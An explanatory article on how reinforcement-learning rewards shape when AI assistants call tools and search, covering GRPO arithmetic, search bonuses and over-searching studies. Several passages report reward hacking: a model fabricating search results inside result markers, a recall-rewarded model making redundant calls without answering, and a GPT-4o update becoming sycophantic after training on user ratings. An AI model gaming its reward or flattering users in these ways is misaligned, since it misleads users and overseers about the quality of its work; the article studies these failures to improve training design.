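# Incentive design for tool use and search in deployed AI assistants

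## How an assistant learns when to use a tool

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one token, or small piece, at a time. Without tools, a model has only what it learned in training. It cannot look up this morning's news, and it makes mistakes in long multiplications. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, calculators and programs that run code. A tool call is a model's structured request to run one of these tools and receive its output. Each call takes time and money, and some calls do not improve the answer. In current assistants, the model mostly decides when a call is worth making.

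*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers gradually handed models the choice of when to use a tool. At first, developers left the model unchanged and explained the tools in its instructions. Then they trained models to imitate examples of good tool use. Since about 2024 they have turned more and more to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models (since retired from ChatGPT) when to use tools as well as how. The choice of what to score matters a great deal, because an assistant scored for correct answers can turn out quite different from one scored for searches.

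### One question through the loop

OpenAI's announcement does not describe the rewards the company used, so the mechanism is easier to see in an openly published system. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to answer factual questions using a search engine that covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For one question, the model had to name the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born.

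The instructions tell the model to reason first whenever it gets new information, and to write a query between two markers if it finds that it lacks some knowledge. The model notes what it has to find out, then writes a query about the fragrance. At the closing marker, the surrounding software halts the model, runs the query and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues with those passages as part of its input. From these it gets the name Britney Spears, and a second query, for her birthplace, returns a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer between a separate pair of markers or reaches its limit on actions, which was four in these experiments.

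The model could answer at this point, but it writes that it needs to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. It searches for the town's location, receives a passage about its railway history, and only then gives the right answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the second search had already supplied enough information, and they describe the third as self-verification. That description is generous, because the model doesn't mention checking anything before the third query, and the query already contains the city and state it is meant to find.

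Search improves the model's answers. A comparison model trained without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Across seven sets of questions, the larger of the two main models, with search, matched the reference answer 43% of the time on average, compared with 28% for training without search and 30% for a standard setup that retrieves passages once and then answers. The trouble with the third search is that the training gave the model no reason to stop searching.

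### What training does to the policy

A model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next token, including the one that opens a search query, based on all the text so far. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them, and adjusting the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

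A model can learn when to search without being told. Suppose it searches in two of five attempts at a question, and those two receive higher rewards. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making it a little more likely to search on similar questions. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model routinely searches on questions of that kind.

A single complete attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls and answer, is a rollout. To know whether a rollout did well, training needs something to compare it with. One widely used method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in which the model attempts the same question several times and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. Jin and colleagues tried both methods. In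 GRPO, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that rollout, r is the list of rewards for all rollouts on the question, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above its group's average, and a negative one that it scored below, as *OR Else* (2026) spells out; a small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less so, with limits on how far the policy may move at once and how far it may drift from a reference model.

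If two of five rollouts give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other three give a wrong answer and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one gets about −0.82.

In this basic form of the method, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A search that found the answer and a search that found nothing new therefore get equal credit if they are in the same successful rollout. If all five rollouts give the right answer, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, however many searches each rollout used. Jin and colleagues left the passages returned by the search engine out of the update because the model did not write them. Including them lowered the average score from 43% to 34%.

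### Three places where an incentive can enter

A company shapes a model most directly through the training reward. It also shapes what users get by using metrics to choose which candidate model to ship, and its need to earn money is a further influence.

OpenAI describes the training reward and the launch decision as separate parts of its process. It says the reward takes into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. To decide whether to launch a finished candidate, OpenAI uses test sets, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks and a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares the versions. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

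Usage patterns appear in the launch review but not in the list of training considerations. If a candidate model led people to send more messages, that could have counted in its favour at launch, even though no rollout had been rewarded for it. This kind of selection is less precise than training. OpenAI reported five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, so it was choosing among a modest number of finished models, while training makes a vast number of small corrections. Still, a company that selects by the same measure at every release will end up with models that do well on it.

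Revenue affects the model less directly than the reward or the launch measures do, because someone has to build revenue, or something that moves with it, into one of them. When OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it stated that ads do not influence answers and that it does not optimize for time spent. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept apart from the responses would create an incentive to optimize for engagement. In effect, the two companies disagree about how well revenue can be kept out of the reward and the launch measures. Revenue also does not always favour more activity, since each extra search under a flat subscription is an expense to the company.

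An incentive in one of these places need not affect the others. A company that profits from clicks has not necessarily trained its model to get them, and a company with no advertising can still write a careless training reward. Anyone who claims that an assistant searches, asks, or suggests for the wrong reasons has to explain where the incentive entered and how it came to affect the model's behaviour.

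### Outcomes, events and proxies

An outcome reward depends on the final result, such as a correct answer. An event reward is given for a tool call, search or click, whatever came of it. Jin and colleagues used a pure outcome reward, which gave a reward only if the final answer matched the reference answer. The field uses these terms more loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists under outcome rewards one that grows with the number of times a model retries its search, so long as its output has the right format. That is an event reward on the definitions here, because the model receives it whether or not the retries find anything.

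Nearly every reward is also a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. This includes outcome rewards. A designer who wants correct answers might reward exact matches with a reference answer. If the only reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", a model that writes "McComb, MS" gets no reward, though any reader would accept its answer. Exact matching usually tracks correctness closely enough to be useful.

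Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if a model has never been rewarded for searching, a search is fair evidence that it lacked some information. Once searches are rewarded, they become weaker evidence because the model has another reason to search.

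Training on a sensible measure can still produce unwanted behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the updated model became markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate their effect.

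At the launch review, OpenAI gave more weight to good results on the test sets and in the A/B test than to some expert testers' comments that the model felt slightly off. User approval had been used both to train the model and to decide what to ship, so the second check would miss the same problems as the first.

### When a search is worth making

To say that a model searches too much, one needs a standard for the right amount. Decision theory has had one for a long time. *ToolGate* (2026) treats the tool call as a value-of-information problem, a notion it traces to Howard's work of 1966: an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in its final performance exceeds the cost. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, build their evaluation of tool use on the same comparison. For a question with a right answer, write p₀ for the chance of getting it right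 without search, p₁ for the chance with search, v for the value of a correct answer and c for the cost of searching. Then the rule is to search when

v(p₁ − p₀) > c

The cost c covers more than the search provider's fee. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens the model generates, the tool itself, access to stored memory, and retries. It also points out that costs compound, because the output of one step becomes text the model has to process in the next. The user's waiting time belongs in c as well.

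Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p₀ = 0.90 without searching and p₁ = 0.93 after searching. Let a correct answer be worth v = 1, and let each search subtract c = 0.05. Searching adds only 0.03 in expected value, so it is not worthwhile. Now suppose the designer adds an event reward of 0.10 for each search, perhaps because the model uses its tools too rarely. Searching now earns the policy 0.13 before the 0.05 is subtracted, so the policy does better by searching, even though nothing about the question or the user has changed.

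The bonus lowers the threshold for searching on every question. A search that would otherwise have to raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points to be worth making is now worth making even if it lowers accuracy, as long as the drop is less than 5 points.

| p₀ | p₁ | Gain in accuracy | Net value of searching | Net reward with a bonus of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
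| 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

The bonus changes the decision in the middle two rows, where answering directly was best. In the third row, the reward favours a search that costs money and makes the answer worse. The bonus doesn't change the decision in the first row, where the model badly needs help.

All of this assumes that training penalizes the model for searching. A pure outcome reward like that of Jin and colleagues omits c, so a search is worth making if it has any chance of helping. That alone can produce over-searching, which means searching when it does not improve the response. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that current agents tend to call tools even when they could answer directly. Without a search penalty, the bonus of 0.10 would give searching a higher reward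 than answering directly, even where searching lowered accuracy by almost 10 points.

Web search makes answers worse often enough to matter. Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 people, things and other entities from real chat logs, once without web search and once with search required, and had another model check the facts. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did well without search on 150 of the 500, but search made its answer worse on 48 of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it. Picking the better of its two answers for each entity raises the average to 0.94, with a search on only 39% of the entities. Some of that rise is surely luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the better of two varying answers will beat their average. The rest comes from searching only when it helps. When GPT-5.5 could choose whether to search, it searched on 32%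 of the entities and scored 0.85, no better than without search.

Choosing well is hard because p₀ and p₁ can't be observed directly. *ToolGate* notes that a single rollout shows the result with the search or without it, never both. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each question. Usually some of them search and others don't, and the difference between their average rewards is a rough estimate of the search's value. When training rewards correct answers and penalizes searches, that difference estimates how the two sides of the decision rule compare, but adding an event reward changes what it estimates.

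Dividing by the spread then gives even a small bonus a strong effect. Suppose all five rollouts on one question are correct, two with a search and three without. With a charge of 0.05 and no bonus, the two that searched get a reward of 0.95 and the others get 1.00. Their advantages are about −1.22 and +0.82, so the policy learns to answer such questions directly. With a bonus of 0.10, the two that searched get 1.05, and the advantages become +1.22 for searching and −0.82 for answering directly. These figures are the same as in the earlier example, where the rollouts differed in whether the answer was right. On questions the model already gets right every time, a reward difference of 0.05 therefore pushes the policy as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer did there.

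## What happens when the tool call itself is rewarded

Designers often start rewarding tool calls because a model has stopped making them, or never began. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already occurs some of the time. If none of a model's attempts at a question includes a search, training can't compare searching with answering directly, and the model cannot learn that a search would have helped. A model's first searches may also be poor. If it writes them in a form the software can't read, or looks for the wrong thing, the attempts with a search will score below the others, and training will discourage searching before the model learns to do it well.

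In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded a version of Llama, Meta's open model, for good answers from the start, it skipped the search engine entirely and answered from memory. *S1-VL* (2026) added a bonus for tool use after its model, which reasons about scientific images, stopped calling tools altogether. A bonus like this is easy to add and does get models to make calls, but what else they learn depends on exactly what earns the reward.

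### A search reward that ends

Song and colleagues divided training into two stages. In the first, which used 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for putting its reasoning, queries and answer in the required format, whether or not the answer was right. In the second, which used 8,148 questions, they removed the search reward and deducted 2 points for a format error. They also rewarded the answer by its F1 score, which is twice the number of words it shared with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. "McComb", marked against "McComb, Mississippi", would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, while exact matching would give it 0.

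The first stage is close to a pure event reward. A rollout can search for anything, write nonsense between the answer markers and still receive full marks. This does little harm because a second search adds nothing to the 0.5, and because the reward soon stops affecting training. Once every attempt includes a search and has the right format, they all score 1, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another. From then on, the model has to answer well to increase its reward.

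In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) later tested the finished R1-Searcher model on four sets of English questions and counted about two searches per question. Many of these questions require combining two or more facts, so two searches is hardly excessive. The search reward seems to have worked without creating a habit of needless searching.

The format rules caused more trouble. During training, the model sometimes wrote the markers that normally enclose search results and made up the documents between them without running a search. Song and colleagues revised the rules to stop this and other kinds of reward hacking.

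### Rewards for searching again

R1-Searcher's first stage teaches a model to search once. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) aims to teach a model to search again when its first search fails. It rewards every search after the first, provided that the rollout ends with a complete answer, even if that answer is wrong or the first search succeeded. A model can therefore earn the retry reward by searching again for something it has already found.

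Dao and Le trained a small Llama model on documents about the Apollo 3 mission, once with the retry reward and once without. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the reward, compared with 25% without it. The test set covered only 32 passages, and these percentages fit 15 and 8 correct answers out of 32. Both models then got steadily worse, falling to 0% by step 450 with the reward and by step 700 without it, so the gain lasted for only a small part of the 1,000 training steps. Dao and Le suggest overfitting or unstable training as the cause. The retry reward can't be the whole cause, since the model trained without it also collapsed.

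Shi and colleagues at Huawei used a larger bonus with much stricter conditions. Their model made 14 attempts at each question. An attempt that searched and answered correctly earned an extra 1.0, but only if none of the 14 attempts had answered correctly without searching.

Before this training, one of their two models made 1.85 rounds of searches per question on a set of hard web questions and answered 27.9% of them correctly. Afterwards it made 2.51 rounds and answered 37.6% correctly. Each round can contain up to five queries, so the model made more queries than rounds. In the English tests, the new model made between 9 and 15 queries per question, while R1-Searcher made about two. On the hard web questions, translated into English, the new model answered 26.1% correctly and R1-Searcher 13.7%. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia, the new model scored 58.4% with 10.4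 queries per question, and R1-Searcher scored 57.9% with 2.3.

The extra searching coincided with a large gain on hard questions and almost none on the older ones. We can't attribute these results to the bonus, because the two models also differ in their training questions, search engines and training languages.

### Eighteen calls where three would do

Some tasks come with a list of the calls that solve them, and a designer can reward a model for matching the list. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models on chemistry questions that come with such lists and need 3.15 calls on average. To find a compound's molecular weight, for example, a model must look up the compound's number in the PubChem database and pass that number to a second tool, which returns the weight.

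Two natural ways to score the model's calls against the list are recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made, and precision, the share of the model's calls that were needed. Dariani and colleagues rewarded one model for recall alone, counting a call only if it used the right tool with the right arguments. They left out the usual warm-up on worked examples so that it would not mask a flaw in the reward.

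Before training, the model already chose tools reasonably well, with 86.17% recall and 85.09% precision. Training raised recall to 98.25% but cut precision to 19.70%. The trained model made 18.33 calls per question, and 49.6% of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it used up its budget without giving an answer. The reward did not depend on the answer, and stopping to write one meant giving up further chances to match the list.

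The average of 18.33 calls exceeds the 16-call budget that Dariani and colleagues describe, and they do not explain the difference. The rules limit a rollout to 16 turns and specify one call per turn, but the model may have made several calls in some turns. The precision and recall figures imply that only about 15.7 calls per question were scored, so the average may also include unscored calls.

Adding precision to the reward solved the problem. The F1 score, which Song and colleagues applied to words, can also combine the precision and recall of tool calls. If the model makes n calls, of which m match the g needed ones, then

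recall = m / g, precision = m / n, F1 = 2m / (n + g)

If a question needs 3 calls, a model that makes exactly those 3 has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1. A model that makes 18 calls, including those 3, also has a recall of 1, but its F1 is 6/21, or about 0.29.

The same formula shows when a doubtful call is worth making. If a further call has probability q of matching one of the needed calls that are still missing, making it raises the expected F1 only if

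q > m / (n + g)

which is half the current F1. A model that has made 2 correct calls out of 3, and no others, has an F1 of 0.8 and should make another call only if it has a better than 40% chance of being right. Under recall alone, any chance above zero is enough. F1 thus does the job of the cost c in the rule for when a search is worth making, though the designer never has to set a price.

Dariani and colleagues tried three versions of the F1 reward and found that its precision term was enough to prevent excessive tool calls. All three models averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, within 0.1 of the number needed. At most 3.9% of their calls repeated a tool, and no model ran out of budget before answering in any episode. Training was least steady with the version that also gave credit for the answer.

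*One Policy Is Enough* makes a strong case against rewarding recall alone. Its remedy is harder to apply to a general assistant, because someone must know in advance which calls a question needs. A user who asks an assistant to compare two phones doesn't supply a list of correct searches, and many different searches may work. F1 would penalize a model that reached the right answer using searches that weren't on the list.

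*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is more lenient. It also starts from a recall reward, which it recognizes encourages extra calls, and adds a penalty only when the model exceeds a call budget. The budget grows with the number of calls a task needs, so a task that needs 4 calls allows 6 before the penalty begins. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. Some of its training tasks need no tools, and on those the model earns the full reward if it makes no calls and no reward if it makes any.

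### Partial credit for the wrong tool

A reward can also score a single call badly. A call consists of a tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values, and designers often give credit for each part so that a near miss earns more than a complete failure. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MATCH* that adding up the parts can reward a call to the wrong tool. Tracking an order and cancelling it might both require just an order number. If the tool's name is worth 0.4 and the argument's name and value are worth 0.3 each, a model that cancels an order the user wanted to track earns 0.6.

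Liu and colleagues use those weights but make each part depend on the one before. Arguments earn nothing unless the tool is right, and values earn nothing unless the argument names are right. On API-Bank, a test of tool calling, their model scored 72.19%. With otherwise the same training, it scored 65.33% with an additive reward, which gives partial credit even when the tool is wrong, and 64.82% with an all-or-nothing reward.

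Their reward nevertheless has the same gap as the chemistry model's recall reward. It averages the scores over the needed calls, so extra calls don't affect it. This doesn't seem to have caused much trouble. The model scored 80.39% on a separate test of whether it refrains from calling irrelevant tools, slightly above the 79.50% for the model with the additive reward. This is possibly because Liu and colleagues split longer tasks into single steps for training, which left less room for extra calls in each rollout.

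### Why a small bonus can have a large effect

A designer who gives 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for a search may think of the bonus as a tie-breaker. Under GRPO, the bonus can count for much more when every answer is right, as in the earlier example, or when every answer is wrong.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard question and gets it wrong every time. Two of the attempts include a search and earn the bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A bonus of 0.01 or 10 would give practically the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces the two searches as strongly as if they had produced right answers, even though they didn't help.

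The bonus shrinks back to its intended size when some answers are right and others wrong. If one of the two attempts with a search is right, and one of the two without, the rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 0. The right answers get advantages of about +1.09 with the search and +0.90 without it. The bonus makes a difference of about 0.2 in advantage, compared with 2 when every answer was wrong. It has the most influence on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

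Some training methods filter out questions on which the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. Lin and colleagues describe one such method, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. The filter was not designed to address search bonuses, but it would also remove the cases in which a search bonus is the only difference in reward between attempts.

The designer can also change the conditions for the bonus. The table shows the advantage of the two attempts that searched in a group of four, with a bonus of 0.1.

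| Result of the four attempts | No bonus | Bonus for any search | Bonus for a right answer with a search | Bonus only if no attempt was right without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| All right | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right only with a search | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right only without a search | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the model earns the search bonus only when its answer is right, the bonus has no effect on questions the model always gets wrong. But it still encourages the model to search on questions it always gets right, where it least needs to.

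The last column follows the rule that Shi and colleagues used (though they reward only right answers, and their bonus was 1.0), and it is identical to the column with no bonus. Their bonus applies only when every right answer came from a rollout that searched, so it raises the reward for each right answer from 1 to 2 and leaves the wrong ones at 0. Doubling every reward also doubles the spread, so the advantages stay the same. Under their formula, the bonus can matter only by making a right answer count for more relative to correct format. The bonus is very safe, but it probably had little to do with the rise in searching. Hard questions and a reward for answering them may have been enough to cause it.

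### When the bonus requires a right answer

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested a bonus for right answers that used a tool, and its effect depended on the model. They trained two models that answer questions about images and can call a tool to crop and enlarge part of a picture. Qwen3-VL had already learned to use this tool before the experiment, but Qwen2.5-VL had not. In one version of the training, the reward for a right answer was 0.1 higher if the model had called the tool.

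Ma and colleagues tested each model at regular intervals, with and without the tool, to see which answers the calls corrected and which they spoiled. The bonus led Qwen2.5-VL to call the tool much more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on those it got right. As a result, the calls corrected more answers but also spoiled more. The bonus made little difference for Qwen3-VL, which Ma and colleagues attributed to the model's earlier practice with the tool. Group normalization may be part of the reason. If a model already calls the tool in most of its successful attempts, nearly all of them earn the bonus, so the bonus does little to distinguish between them.

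These results are some evidence that a call bonus does not always do harm. Qwen2.5-VL also called the tool too rarely when trained without a bonus. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that it still got wrong after this training, with or without the tool. It had not called the tool on 271 of them. Two of the authors checked a sample of 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. A designer would reasonably want more calls after seeing those failures, but the bonus also produced more calls on questions the model could already answer. Ma and colleagues recommend rewarding the model for successfully correcting what it would otherwise get wrong, instead of for how often it calls the tool.

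*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a similar bonus that also required a correct answer. The share of rollouts that used a tool rose from about 20% at the start to 100% by the end, but accuracy improved only marginally. One would expect this from the second row of the table, because whenever a model answers a question correctly both with and without the tool, the bonus favours the attempts with the tool until no others remain.

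An increase in accuracy during training can easily make such a bonus look better than it is. In experiments without a bonus, Ma and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the change in their models' performance to improvements that also appeared without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL trained with no access to the tool did about as well on the test without the tool as the version trained with it (0.644 against 0.636). Shi and colleagues observed that searches and rewards rose together as their model trained, and took this as a sign that more searching led to better answers. It may have, but the two would also rise together if the model were getting better at the task for other reasons while it learned to search more.

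### Which conditions make a call bonus safe

A temporary bonus for tool use has the best record, although the behaviour may persist after the reward is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two stages, much as Song and colleagues did, and rewarded tool use only in the first. In the second stage the model still made about three to five calls per question, while a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one. The paper presents this as a lasting skill rather than reward hacking. That may be right, but a useless habit could also have lasted, because the second stage rewarded accuracy and did not penalise calls that did no harm.

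How the model uses tools therefore depends a good deal on what the first stage rewards. Rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led the model to make many redundant calls, while rewarding calls only when the final answer was right led it to make few calls and explore less. R1-Searcher avoided both problems by rewarding only the first search, regardless of its result.

A cap of that sort limits how many calls a model makes, but it doesn't measure whether the first one was necessary. If Song and colleagues had kept their 0.5 reward throughout training, training would have rewarded the model for searching once on every question, including those it could answer from memory. Similarly, the budget in *Synthesize and Reward* stops a model from making 18 calls when 4 would be enough, but still allows it to make 6.

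Requiring a correct answer is only a limited safeguard against pointless tool calls, because a model can make a call it doesn't need, or ignore the result, and still answer correctly. A permanent bonus for tool calls should also require some evidence that the call contributed to the answer.

*ToolVision* (2026) gathers that evidence before reinforcement learning begins. It has the model attempt each question with and without tools and counts the right answers. Questions that the model often gets right with a tool but rarely without one carry a bonus for rollouts that call at least one tool, cause no tool errors and give the right answer. Other questions carry no bonus, and every question carries a penalty for calls above a set limit. The difference between the two success rates directly estimates p₁ − p₀ in the rule for when to search, before any bonus has given the model another reason to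 call.

The estimate requires extra computation and can go out of date. A model may learn during training to answer some of these questions without the tool, and the bonus would then reward calls the model no longer needs. Repeating the paired attempts periodically would detect this.

For a model that doesn't search at all, the most sensible place to start is the approach of Song and colleagues, which gives a flat reward for the first search over a few hundred questions and then removes it. A permanent bonus is much harder to justify. A designer who wants one should limit it to questions where paired attempts show that the tool helps, and should cap the number of calls.

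## Why assistants search too much when only the answer is rewarded

A model can learn to search too much even without a bonus for searching, because a pure outcome reward leaves out the cost c. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the example of a tool call that raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.0001. At that rate a model would make 10,000 calls for each additional right answer, and the reward would still favour making them.

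Rewarding only the answer neither encourages nor discourages searches that don't affect it. These searches can still become a habit, because basic GRPO credits them along with the rest of a successful rollout.

How much a model searches can then depend on details unrelated to the reward. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model trained with the same exact-match reward but different training algorithms. On questions that usually need a single fact, the model averaged 1.02 searches when trained with REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm, and 1.96 when trained with PPO, which uses a second model to predict the reward. Both versions answered 52.0% correctly, so the reward did nothing to discourage the extra searches. The PPO version also made about two searches on questions that combine several facts, so it wasn't adjusting to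 the difficulty of the question. Xu and colleagues blame poor predictions by the second model, which is plausible but untested.

### How tool calls grow during training

Zeng and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by running Python code, and rewarded only the final answer. During training, their 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on a test set from competitions. They also estimated a generous upper limit on tool calls for each problem, based on the model's successful attempts before reinforcement learning. The trained models consistently exceeded this limit.

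To test whether the reward caused the extra calls, or whether the model had simply learned to tackle harder problems, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model trained only for right answers made 2.2 calls per problem and was 92.3% accurate. With the penalty, it made 0.3 calls and was 92.4% accurate, so most of the calls had been unnecessary. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 per problem, but accuracy also fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, so some of the lost calls may have been useful.

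A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, behaved roughly as a designer would hope when rewarded only for right answers. Its calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 on the grade-school problems and rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and 4.1 on two years of competition problems, where its accuracy more than doubled. The penalty on calls later cut them by a further 61% with little change in accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues warn that their results, which come from running code, may not carry over to search engines. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, found similar growth in a small model that they trained at Tencent to search Wikipedia. They took questions that the model had answered correctly at training step 20 and grouped them by whether it had used zero, one or two searches. By step 240, the model was searching substantially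 more on all three groups. Some answers were still right but took more searches, and others had become wrong because irrelevant passages had misled the model.

This comparison probably exaggerates the change. If you pick questions that a model happened to answer correctly with few searches, it will tend to do worse on them the second time, even without any training in between. The total number of searches per training batch doesn't have this problem, and it rose moderately, from about 320 to over 370 by step 300 (roughly 16%).

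Two examples from Chen and colleagues show how a search can be redundant or harmful. Asked which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*, the model wrote that it wasn't familiar with the album and looked it up. With search switched off, the same model recalled that the group was Die Antwoord. Another question depended on when Maurice Pialat and Arline Burks Gant died. Without search, the model remembered that Pialat died in 2003 and that Gant lived until 2011. With search, it received passages about a Barbara Stoddard Burks, decided that she might be the same person as Gant, and got the answer wrong. (Chen and colleagues' remedy, AKBE, trains the model on comparisons of this kind.)

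The first example suggests that models also over-search because they misjudge what they know. Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. On problems that Qwen3-8B got right more than 90% of the time unaided, it still made an average of 2.2 calls when it had the tool. On problems it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made none. A model like this needs to make fewer calls and shift some of them from easy problems to hard ones.

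A model's internal state already contains some of the information needed to decide when to search. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trained a small classifier to predict from that state whether a question required a tool. When transferred to ordinary factual questions, the classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on those factual questions reduced searches more than the best alternative did on four of six question sets, with comparable or better accuracy. If the reward never penalizes searching, training does little to teach the model to use this information itself.

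Over-searching can also have causes other than the lack of a search penalty in the reward. *SAAS* (2026) tested two search-trained models on questions that could be answered without search. StepSearch searched on 99.9% of them and HiPRAG on 100%, although HiPRAG's training had scored individual steps as well as the answer. A model trained with the paper's own penalty for redundant searches searched on 45.9%.

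### Questions with no answer

The most thorough measurement of over-searching is *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apple and Duke University. Its test, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out something essential, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the American state. Each kind is paired with answerable questions of similar length and subject, so that a model can't identify the unanswerable ones by their style.

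The right response to the unanswerable questions is to abstain, which means not giving a definite answer. Saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem and asking what the user meant all count as abstaining. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 84 of the 100 responses checked.

Xie and colleagues combine accuracy and expense in a measure called tokens per correct response, or TPC:

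TPC = total of (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

Here g is the number of tokens the model generates for a question, x is the number it reads, including retrieved passages, and s is the number of searches. A proper abstention counts as correct. Suppose the model generates 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once for each question. The total per question is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000, and if half of the responses are correct, the TPC is 2,000.

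The weight of 500 that TPC gives each search looks too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million generated tokens, so TPC greatly understates the cost of searching for cheap models.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search engine, including GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and several versions of Qwen and Llama. They allowed up to ten searches per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points) and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper reports these changes in relative terms, as 24.0% and 12.8%. Average TPC doubled from 382 to 765.

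Much of the loss in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. (The published average of 54.7% is about a point higher than the nine models' figures imply.) For most of these models, search helped a lot on answerable questions and hurt slightly on unanswerable ones. They were also poor at abstaining even without search, when they recognised a question with missing information only 28% of the time.

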